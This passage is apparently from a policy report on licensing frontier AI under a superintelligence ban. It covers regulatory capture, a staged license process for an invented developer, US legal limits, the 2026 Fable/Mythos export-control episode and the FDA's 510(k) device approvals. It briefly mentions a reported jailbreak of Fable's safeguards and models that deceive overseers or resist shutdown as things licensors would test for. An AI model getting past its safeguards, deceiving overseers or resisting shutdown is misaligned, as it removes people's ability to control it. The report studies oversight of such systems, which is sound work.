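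Support from large companies is therefore hard to interpret. Representative Sam Liccardo said in September 2026 that both large developers and safety advocates backed disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The companies may want safer AI or fewer competitors, or they may expect the audits to be easy.

Under a ban on superintelligence, leniency toward the largest companies is much more dangerous than keeping newcomers out of the largest training runs, because the largest companies are the most likely to build what the ban forbids. Keeping newcomers out has an advantage, since inspectors can watch five companies more easily than fifty. But a few protected companies with the only legal advanced AI could become too powerful for any licensor to refuse.

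### Ways to limit capture

Fees can reduce the disadvantage to small companies if they rise with the cost of the training run. A 1% fee would be $10 million for a $1 billion run and $500,000 for a $50 million run. The applicant should pay whether or not it gets a license, and the money should go to the treasury, so that the licensor's budget doesn't depend on keeping applicants happy. Most of the cost of applying comes from preparing evidence, though, so a public laboratory would also have to run some of the tests for small applicants.

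A licensing agency needs its own technical staff and computers to check what applicants tell it. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can hire researchers able to test leading models, although it has mostly relied on companies to give it access voluntarily. A law could bar reviewers from working for applicants for two years after leaving the agency, but this would make the jobs less attractive, so the agency would have to pay more.

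Exempting small developers would remove their costs altogether, but it matters how a law defines "small". The FRONTIER Act's two upper tiers depend on revenue as well as spending, so a developer with less than $50 million in revenue over three years is in neither, even if it spends billions. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, said at its launch in 2024 that it would sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. A company like that would need no verifier under the bill, although the secretary could still issue an emergency order against it. For a ban, an exemption based on what the company builds would be much safer.

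A law can assign the promotion of an industry and its safety review to separate agencies. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for American nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and most of the rest later became part of the Energy Department. That department now also promotes AI through the Genesis Mission, a program that uses AI to speed up research, so Hawley's choice of that department would bring back some of the old conflict. The House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has the same problem because it would have the Commerce Department's AI center both speed up the secure adoption of AI and measure its risks. The Sanders bill is better in this respect because its sponsors describe a department for protecting the public from AI.

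The table gives a rough judgment of each candidate as the proposals now stand:

| | New department | Energy Department | Private verifiers | US–China council | 15-country council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Weak at first | Strong | Strong | Depends on its technical body | Depends on its secretariat |
| Independence from politicians | Weak | Weak | Fairly strong | Weak | Weak |
| Access to secrets | Strong | Very strong | Strong, by law | Limited by distrust | Limited by distrust |
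| Speed | Slow to start | Fast | Fast | Slow | Moderate |
| Public accountability | Strong | Moderate, as tests are classified | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Resistance to capture | Moderate | Moderate | Weak if developers choose them | Strong, unless the two trade approvals | Moderate, as votes can be bought |

Dividing the work would avoid some of these weaknesses. For systems below the largest scale, verifiers assigned and paid by the government could collect the evidence, and a national agency with no duty to promote AI could decide whether to grant the license. Giving a second country a veto would add delay and bargaining, but this is justified for the largest training runs. The national laboratories could test the models from those runs for the agency, since they already have the computers and security clearances.

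## How a license application would run

Suppose Congress creates such an agency and requires a license for any system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. An invented company, Alder, wants to train a general coding agent with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take 10,000 H100 chips about 87 days.

The steps Alder would go through resemble existing approval regulation in the United States. A drug company tests a new medicine on people, usually in three stages, then asks the FDA for permission to sell it. An aircraft maker needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for its design and a production certificate to build copies. A power company has traditionally needed a construction permit to build a nuclear reactor and an operating license to run it. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts mainly the aircraft process to AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.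 The example below follows that proposal but adds its own deadlines and a separate permission for internal use.

| Step | Decision | Papers | Licensor's deadline | If the licensor stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declaration | Does the run need a license? | Planned compute, data centers, outputs, any earlier model used | 15 days | Alder must apply |
| 2. Permission to train | May training start? | Design, data, timetable, forecasts of ability, safety and security measures | 90 days | No training |
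| 3. Checkpoints | May training continue? | Test results compared with the forecasts | 3 days | Training continues only if results match the forecasts |
| 4. Internal use | May staff use the model, and for what? | Tests of the finished model, list of its tools, monitoring plan | 30 days | The model stays in its sandbox |
| 5. Release | May customers use it, and in what form? | Full evidence of safety | 90 days | No release |
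| 6. Changes | Does the license cover the changed system? | Description of the change, repeated tests | 60 days if major, 30 if moderate | Major changes wait, moderate ones go ahead |
| 7. Revocation | Must Alder stop? | The licensor's findings, Alder's reply | Suspension at once, final decision in 60 days | The suspension stands unless a court lifts it |

If the licensor used all its time, Alder would wait 225 days before release, on top of the 87 days of training.

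### Permission to train

In *Certified Safe*, the developer first reports how much compute it plans to use. Officials can require a license for a run slightly below the compute threshold if the design is unusual. The application to train must then include forecasts of what the model will be able to do at each stage. Officials examine these forecasts most closely because they determine how much protection the run needs. Developers have a reason to forecast accurately. If they predict too much ability, they pay for security they don't need, and if they predict too little, officials may stop the run.

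The most important choice at this step is whether an application is approved automatically if the regulator doesn't respond in time. Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. When the maker of thalidomide applied in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept the drug off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Doctors in other countries then discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Congress changed the law in 1962, and a drug company now has to wait for the FDA's approval, however long it takes.

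A company may still begin testing a drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the FDA stops it. That is reasonable for a trial with a few dozen volunteers, because doctors can monitor them and stop the treatment. But Alder's training run could produce a model that escapes or is stolen, so it should not begin without explicit approval. The treaty draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would approve mid-sized runs automatically after 30 days, which is the same rule as for drug trials, the more lenient part of drug law.

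### Checkpoints during training

Alder saves a copy of the model every 5 × 10²⁴ operations, about once every two weeks, and tests it. In Salvador's schematic, a developer whose results fall outside the predicted range has to revise its forecasts and may have to increase security. Officials can also stop the run, for example if the model matches the best existing models a third of the way through.

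Stopping training is expensive. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, 10,000 idle chips cost $480,000 a day, so the licensor gets only three days, and training continues by default when the results are as expected. Abilities can appear between checkpoints, so *Certified Safe* suggests running cheap tests very often and the full set less often.

While the model trains, the licensor writes the list of requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment for each one. Aviation regulators similarly required the Airbus A380 to meet the standard rules for large airliners plus 32 special conditions for its unusual features. Doing this work during training saves months, but it lets officials see how good the model is before they finish the requirements, which may tempt them to write ones it can pass. A law could prevent this by fixing the minimum requirements when the developer applies and allowing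 officials only to add to them.

Aircraft makers get a similar guarantee so that they don't have to keep redesigning a plane as rules change. The safety rules in force when a company applies to certify a large airliner generally continue to apply for five years. Five years would be far too long for AI, and even one year might be too long.

### Why review before release comes too late

If the law required review only for releases, Alder could train the model and perhaps use it for months before the law applied. *Certified Safe* points out that someone could steal a model as soon as it exists. Its developer could also use it to develop the next model or trade on financial markets without giving any customer access. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI involved agents running inside the company.

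A company's internal use of a model is hard to police. Salvador rates secret training as a "shallow" difficulty for approval regulation, because it needs large data centers that officials can find, but rates secret deployment as a "deep" one. After a supervised run, a company could copy the model and give it to its engineers without any outside sign. Regulators might depend on an employee to tell them, as they did in 2015, when a Volkswagen employee defied his supervisors and revealed the software used to cheat on emissions tests.

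Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug company makes most of its money from new products, so it has a reason to follow the rules and stay on good terms with the agency that will review the next one. AI developers have a similar reason, since competitors overtake their models within a year or so. But a company that believes its next model will be a superintelligence may not expect to need another license, and that is the case where a ban matters most.

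### Release

Alder now submits its full evidence of safety. The licensor should have complete access to the model and should not tell Alder in advance which experiments it will repeat. If the licensor approves the release, the license lists the permitted uses, and every other use is illegal.

By this point Alder has paid for the training run, which puts pressure on the licensor to approve. In January 1984 a licensing board refused an operating license for the nearly finished Byron nuclear plant in Illinois, after the owner had spent billions of dollars on it. The owner appealed, inspectors did further checks, and the plant had a license before the end of the year. The second decision may have been correct, but refusing is much easier before construction. This is another reason to make permission to train the most demanding step.

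The form of release matters as much as the decision itself. Alder can switch the model off within minutes if it runs the model on its own computers and customers send it requests, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy. In 1937, when a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide turned out to contain a poison used in antifreeze, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the 234 gallons that remained, though more than 100 people had already died. Weights, unlike the elixir, can be copied, so no agency could recover a popular set from thousands of private computers.

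If Alder publishes the model's weights, revoking its license can stop Alder from distributing the model further, but can't stop other people from using it. The licensor should therefore treat such a release as permanent and test the model with its refusals removed and new tools attached, as an attacker might modify it.

### Changes and revocation

Alder will want to update its agent every few weeks. Drug law sorts changes into three groups. A company must get approval before making a major change to how it makes a drug. For some moderate changes, it notifies the FDA and can proceed after 30 days unless the agency objects. It reports minor changes once a year. A company can also add a new safety warning to a drug's label immediately. An AI law should likewise let Alder fix a dangerous flaw at once and report the fix the same day. Giving the agent a new ability, such as control of other computers,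 would count as a major change.

The licensor also has to be able to suspend a license quickly in an emergency. In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX in flight, and the FAA grounded most of those planes in the United States the next day. Permanent withdrawal is much slower. In 2020 the FDA proposed to withdraw Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, because a large trial had found no benefit, but the process took until 2023. An AI licensor needs the power to do both, so that the model stays off while the company contests the withdrawal.

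*Certified Safe* relies on repeated tests, incident reports and inspections after release, without regular renewal of the license. An expiry date would put the burden of proof back on the developer, but ordinary American procedure would weaken that effect. If a company applies for renewal on time, its license for a continuing activity stays valid until the agency decides. Unless Congress wrote an exception, Alder's license would therefore stay valid for as long as the licensor delayed its decision.

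### Where the drug model fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell give several reasons why these steps, copied from drug approval, might not work for AI. The first is that it is unclear what counts as the product. A pill contains the same molecule in the laboratory and in the pharmacy, but a customer can change what a model does by training it further or connecting it to other software. One company may also train the model, another adapt it and a third sell it, so it isn't obvious which of them should apply.

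They also doubt that anyone can estimate the risks. The FDA works with large samples and fairly well-defined harms. It can count, for example, how many of 3,000 patients had a heart attack. With frontier AI, nobody has a complete list of the possible harms, let alone their probabilities. Aircraft certification doesn't solve this problem. *Certified Safe* rates writing a complete list of requirements as a deep challenge, partly because the aviation list reflects many decades of experience.

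The third problem is that harm can spread beyond the people testing the system. A drug's side effects are mostly limited to the people who take it, so a trial with 50 volunteers puts about 50 people at risk. A model with 50 testers could still attack computers anywhere in the world. Starting with a small group of customers will reveal ordinary defects, but it doesn't limit the damage from the kind of system a ban is meant to stop.

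Carpenter and Ezell think regulators can learn from experiments and from milder forms of AI regulation, and that better tests could overcome some of the difficulties of approving AI systems. That is a good reason to develop the licensing process on systems like today's coding agents. Learning the same way on a superintelligence would be reckless, because the FDA improved its rules after disasters that humanity survived, and it might not survive one caused by a superintelligence.

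### What the license should cover

In the example so far, the licenses have covered a training run and then a model. A law could instead license each use of AI, or the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) argues for regulating the company. It discusses frontier AI rules in general, from disclosure to intensive supervision, and doesn't endorse licensing in particular.

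Their first point is that any rule about models has to define what counts as a new model, and developers constantly adjust, combine and extend existing ones. If every adjustment counted, the paperwork would be too burdensome. If only large training runs counted, the rule would miss dangerous changes. A rule about companies can require them to report at regular intervals and before any major decision that could greatly increase capability or risk, whether or not the developer calls the result a new model.

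They also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a spy steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its monitoring. It might own a very capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a weak model that has some, and the two could be dangerous together. In this respect an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug company, because one bad decision by a bank can make a safe account unsafe overnight, while a drug company's later decisions rarely make the pills already in pharmacies more dangerous.

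Regulating by use fails for a different reason. A hospital that buys Alder's agent can't tell whether training has made it deceptive.

As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research in the past year or plans to spend that much this year. This would include a start-up with no revenue, which the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers miss. A company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but banking and labor law already have ways to treat connected companies as one.

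Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold would be far too high for a ban. At $2 per chip-hour, a company could spend just under $1 billion on a single run and perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations, 70 times Alder's licensing threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to developers behind the frontier, and admit that they do not have a very good answer.

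| License for | Covers well | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Dangers during training, theft | Later changes and new tools |
| Model | The abilities of a finished system | Combinations of models |
| Use | Harm in a particular field | Dangers that arise before anyone uses the model |
| Company | Security, secrets, internal use | Small developers below the threshold |

A ban should combine company licenses with permission for individual runs and releases. Alder would need a company license, based on its security and management, before it could apply for any large run. It would then need permission for the run and for the release. The compute threshold would still apply to companies of every size.

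### What American law allows

The president could not set up this process alone. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written while President Biden's 2023 order on AI was in force, concludes that a robust licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. The government could in theory use the Defense Production Act to allocate chips only to companies that met its conditions, but no president had used the allocation power since the Cold War. Export controls generally don't cover publicly available software, so they would not stop Alder from posting its weights online.

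Congress also has to delegate clearly, because under the major questions doctrine courts expect clear authorization before an agency makes decisions of vast economic and political importance. Congress must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, which is usually easy because the Supreme Court has accepted standards as loose as "the public interest". But since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. If Congress left "superintelligence" vague, a court could replace the licensor's definition with its own, unless the law expressly gave the licensor the power to define it.

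Procedure is a bigger obstacle. To change a general rule, such as a compute threshold, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and answer the important ones. This often takes more than a year, and meanwhile better algorithms would allow more capable AI to be trained under the old threshold. Mark and Scher warn that such procedures may be too slow for AI. Congress could let the agency lower a threshold first and take comments afterwards. Individual licenses avoid most of this delay because the agency can decide Alder's case without writing a new rule. It still has to give reasons that would survive in court.

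The First Amendment could also restrict licensing, because a requirement to get permission before speaking is a prior restraint. The Supreme Court has not decided whether AI models count as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but probably not weights, which are instructions for a machine. They advise lawmakers to assume strong protection anyway. A licensing system for speech normally needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government has the burden of justifying a refusal.

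The last condition conflicts with the main purpose of a license, which is to make the applicant prove its case. A 1990 Supreme Court case about licenses for adult businesses in Dallas may offer a way around this. The leading opinion kept the requirements of a prompt decision and court review but dropped the burden on the city, because the city wasn't judging what anyone said. Alder's licensor would be in a similar position if it tested whether the agent breaks into computers or resists shutdown, but its position would be weaker if it refused a license because of what the model writes. Because decisions must be prompt, "silence means no" is safest with a firm deadline and a quick route to a judge who can order a decision.

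If a court saw the tests as judging content, the government would have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly written. Mark and Scher think it could do so for biological weapons, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution without requiring proof of an imminent attack. They worry that some courts would find loss of control too abstract to count as a compelling interest. That would be a problem for a ban on superintelligence, so Congress should include evidence of actual incidents in the law's findings.

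Restrictions on publishing research would be much harder to defend. The government has to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. If the United States adopted MIRI's limits, the limits on research would therefore face more legal risk than the limits on training.

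A license can become a kind of property, which the government may not take away without a fair procedure. Mark and Scher recommend that the law define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. For example, Congress could specify that permission to train a model gives Alder no right to release it. An emergency suspension should survive a legal challenge if a hearing follows soon afterwards. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize and destroy food that inspectors considered rotten without first giving the owner a hearing, because the owner could sue later if the inspectors were wrong.

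## The United States in 2026: approving models one at a time

In June 2026 the American government began to influence when companies could release individual AI models, without a licensing law and with few of the steps in the Alder example. Within a month it had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. The White House maintains that companies don't need permission to release a model.

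### Executive Order 14409

The government's concern began with Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic at first thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. Anthropic instead gave access to a few dozen security vendors and technology companies, and to the US government, through a program called Project Glasswing, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The model reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades.

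President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It requires officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

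The order adds that nothing in this part of it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer is weaker than a prohibition. Officials can't cite the order as authority to require a license, but another clause preserves federal agencies' powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company couldn't rely on the disclaimer to challenge a licensing requirement.

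The classified test is too narrow for a ban on superintelligence. It would not cover a model that was good at deceiving its overseers unless the model was also good at hacking.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

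On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a license, even inside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

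Lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter. Export rules normally apply to every company that sells a listed product, but in these letters the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The company must then apply for a license or stop those transactions. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of these letters for AI models unprecedented.

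The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet restricted foreigners from every country. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the model's weights. Under the export rules, giving someone potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

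The department's best reply is probably that a foreign company could use distillation, training its own model on Fable's answers. The law review essay compares this to reconstructing source code from an ordinary compiled program, which is laborious but possible. Even so, giving a compiled program to a foreigner inside the United States doesn't count as an export. The comparison helps Anthropic, though a court might decide that distillation is different because it is easier.

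In a letter about the order on 18 June, lawmakers asked whether the department had followed the public notice procedure that the law requires for controls on emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June, Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued the government over the order.

### How the controls ended

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The two sides describe it differently. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says the jailbreak gave access to the full hacking ability of Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same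 flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Spencer Fane. Officials may have had other evidence, but they haven't published it.

The two sides also seem to have used different approval standards. Anthropic asked whether the jailbreak let people do anything they couldn't do with existing models. Officials were apparently alarmed that anyone could get around the safeguards at all. Anthropic argued that applying that standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases, because nobody knows how to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Since no written standard existed, Anthropic couldn't have known before the launch which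 test it had to pass. Anthropic's test would be risky under a superintelligence ban if officials ignored small increases in ability, since a series of models that each added a little could all pass.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations without a license. The letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) refers to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that a product reaches the wrong users. The model with fewer safeguards was released again first because the government knew who would use it.

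Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide withdrawal.

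Anthropic also committed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The settlement therefore works partly like a company license, since Anthropic could lose permission to offer Fable because of how it handled a later model.

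### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI received a request instead of an order. Citing one unnamed source, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone.

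It is less clear who approved the partners. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the list of participants with the government. But Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in Fortune that, according to OpenAI, the government had to clear customers first.

CAISI then tested the model, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official also said that the June order bars mandatory licensing, but the order's text does not go that far.

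OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

### A framework that nobody can read

In early August the White House finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but decided not to publish it. Officials presented it to selected companies but didn't let them copy or photograph it. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on the meetings as saying that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. A source quoted in a third Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, summarized the definition as the government telling companies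 that they know when they are making a new frontier model.

During the 30-day review, a developer has to keep the model in a secure environment, limit its employees' access and log everyone who uses it. But officials asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so a company could use earlier versions internally for months before the review began.

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This amounts to a categorical exemption based on how a developer releases a model. A ban on superintelligence should not copy this exemption, because nobody can recall published weights.

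Many companies with less advanced systems will probably be spared a review as well. But Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry didn't know the thresholds or which "trusted partners" would get early access. A small developer can't plan to stay below a threshold it doesn't know, and its competitors may get to use the best models first.

The framework also has no process for companies to report incidents publicly. By 1 December Congress had not passed a law to replace these arrangements, although Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting, according to Lau and colleagues.

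### Why a voluntary review can work like a license

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic was literally a license requirement, though it applied only to foreigners and came after the release. No public document shows that OpenAI needed permission for GPT-5.6. The claim that it did is inferred from the timing, because the government asked OpenAI to limit its model less than two weeks after forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models.

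A company can have good reason to comply with a voluntary request if it fears an order. Suppose that complying delays a launch by three days, while an order would take the model off the market for 18 days. The company would then lose fewer days on average by complying if refusing would raise the chance of an order by more than one in six. The threat of prison and the risk of losing customers for good would make it comply for an even smaller increase.

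Anthropic had taken part in the testing before launching Fable, so taking part doesn't remove the risk. FOX Business' unnamed sources say officials had told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test case for the executive order, then lost trust in the company because it brushed off their concerns. A source close to Anthropic denies that it refused to fix anything, and says officials first asked it by phone, without giving details, to take Fable down within 90 minutes. HSF Kramer advises other companies that cooperation may bring faster and better results than a lawsuit. If companies follow that advice, courts will have few chances to decide whether the government has this power.

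### Whether the government was right to intervene

The security argument comes mainly from administration officials. They had a report that people could get around the safeguards on a publicly available model, and they thought Anthropic wasn't taking it seriously. If the problem was as bad as they believed, waiting for a full study could have allowed attacks on hospitals or banks, whereas a shutdown could be reversed. That is a reasonable case for an emergency power, but it doesn't explain why the officials gave Anthropic no written reasons, even after the model was offline and the immediate danger had passed.

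In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to a president having this power in secret and without explicit authority from Congress. A president could, for example, give his own party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back a model that competes with one from a company he has invested in. The think tank wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, as long as the government discloses them and companies can challenge them in court. Congress might also be able to overturn them.

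These abuses are hypothetical, but the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for fully automated killing or mass domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department had labeled it a supply-chain risk. The dispute gave officials a possible motive for retaliation, though it doesn't prove they acted on it.

Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department approved about two dozen Chinese companies, including some with ties to blacklisted firms or military suppliers, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips or assemble servers with them. House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions.

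Writing for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* that this informal system may be worse than the FDA-style approval the institute opposes. An agency created by Congress must give reasons and allow appeals, and it can use only the powers Congress gave it. Without those limits, officials can punish a company they dislike, which Londoño considers especially dangerous for a product that generates speech. He also concludes that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic took the tests and the government acted against it anyway.

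The think tank Third Way wants a mandatory review instead. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) says the government already has a veto in practice, so it should make its decisions predictable and treat companies equally. He would have CAISI or licensed private verifiers do the reviews, and would make every decision temporary and reversible where possible. He considers CAISI's budget of $15 million a year too small for systematic testing and wants Congress to raise it to at least $100 million.

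Sexton's main evidence of unequal treatment is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had abilities similar to Fable's but drew a very different response. OpenAI also updated a hacking version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, ten days after the order against Anthropic. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that it rivaled Mythos but met far less political resistance. This may be partly because OpenAI aimed its release at security companies and researchers, while Fable was open to the public. A published standard would have let outsiders judge whether that was the reason.

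### Five questions about the process

The table checks each stage for five basic features of a licensing process.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written standard? | None published | None published | Unpublished, with key terms undefined |
| Named licensor? | Yes, the Commerce Department | No, several offices took part | Partly. The NSA director designates models, but several officials review them |
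| Deadline for the government? | No | No | Up to 30 days of access |
| Reasons? | None in the first letter, brief ones later | Only general security concerns, according to one source | No public reasons required |
| Appeal? | None offered in the letters | No formal decision to appeal | No rights under the June order |

Both companies had their models back on general release within three weeks, much less than the 90 days the licensor could spend on Alder's release. But the government never committed to a deadline, so another developer might wait much longer.

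Export rules let companies appeal many decisions to an under secretary of commerce, but the order in Anthropic's case came from the secretary, the under secretary's boss. The export control law also exempts most decisions made under it from the statute ordinarily used to challenge federal agencies in court, so a company that sued would have to argue that the department had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

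The administration could close most of these gaps without Congress. It could publish an unclassified standard, put one office in charge, set itself a deadline and give each developer written reasons. A full right to challenge export controls in court would need a new law.

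## How approval standards weakened for drugs, aircraft and other technologies

Even if the administration published its standard for AI models, officials could gradually require less in practice without changing the written text. Critics have accused American regulators of medical devices, drugs and aircraft of this kind of erosion, and a sociologist found something similar in NASA's space shuttle program. Treaty exemptions can fail too. Critics of American nuclear licensing complain instead that its standard tightened until hardly anyone built reactors.

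### Approval by similarity

Congress put medical devices under the FDA's control in 1976 and sorted them into three classes by risk. Makers of the riskiest devices were supposed to get premarket approval, which requires clinical data. But hospitals were already using many devices that the FDA had never reviewed, so Congress added an easier route, known as the 510(k) process, for new devices that were "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Congress intended makers of the riskiest devices to use this route only temporarily.

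The older device, or predicate, may have reached the market because it resembled an even older one. The chain can go back to a device from before 1976 that nobody tested systematically.

In July 2008 the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip, without a clinical study. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the hip's ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. The new hip combined three features that earlier hips had only separately, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). The chain ended with three hips from before 1976, all long discontinued because so many patients needed another operation.

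In 2010 the joint replacement registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL hip implant needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all artificial hips. DePuy recalled it worldwide that year. By then about 93,000 people had received one of the two versions of the ASR, according to *Living with a recalled implant*.

The other version, which resurfaces the hip joint instead of replacing it, never got FDA approval, as *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* notes. It didn't qualify for the easier route, so DePuy had to submit clinical evidence. The FDA kept this version off the market and allowed the other mainly because it applied a different standard to each.

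A recalled device can still serve as a predicate unless the FDA or a court has formally removed it from the market. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a recalled one. Long chains of predicates are also common outside orthopedics. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes and found that they typically had 33 ancestors over about seven generations.

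Small differences add up along a chain like that:

risk after n generations = original risk × (1 + increase per generation)ⁿ

If each device is 5% riskier than its predicate, a reviewer will probably never notice, but after seven generations the risk is 41% higher than the original's, and after 20 it is 2.7 times as high.

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, to review the process. The institute's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) concluded that the process could not become a real test of whether devices are safe and work as long as makers only have to show that a new device resembles an older one. Of the devices with new technological characteristics that it ruled on in 2005–2007, the FDA found 99.5% substantially equivalent to older ones. The institute's committee wanted Congress to replace the process eventually. The FDA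 and the industry disagreed, according to FDAnews' *IOM* (2011), and the process is still in use.

The committee saw no public health crisis and did not claim that cleared devices were generally dangerous. It said the available data were too poor to support confident conclusions either way.

Whether this counts as erosion is debatable, because Congress wrote a weak standard in the first place, but the time limit did slip. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to schedule the move to premarket approval for the riskiest class, yet at the end of 2012 manufacturers could still use the easier route for 19 types of device in that class. The FDA did not require premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips until 2016, 40 years after the original law.

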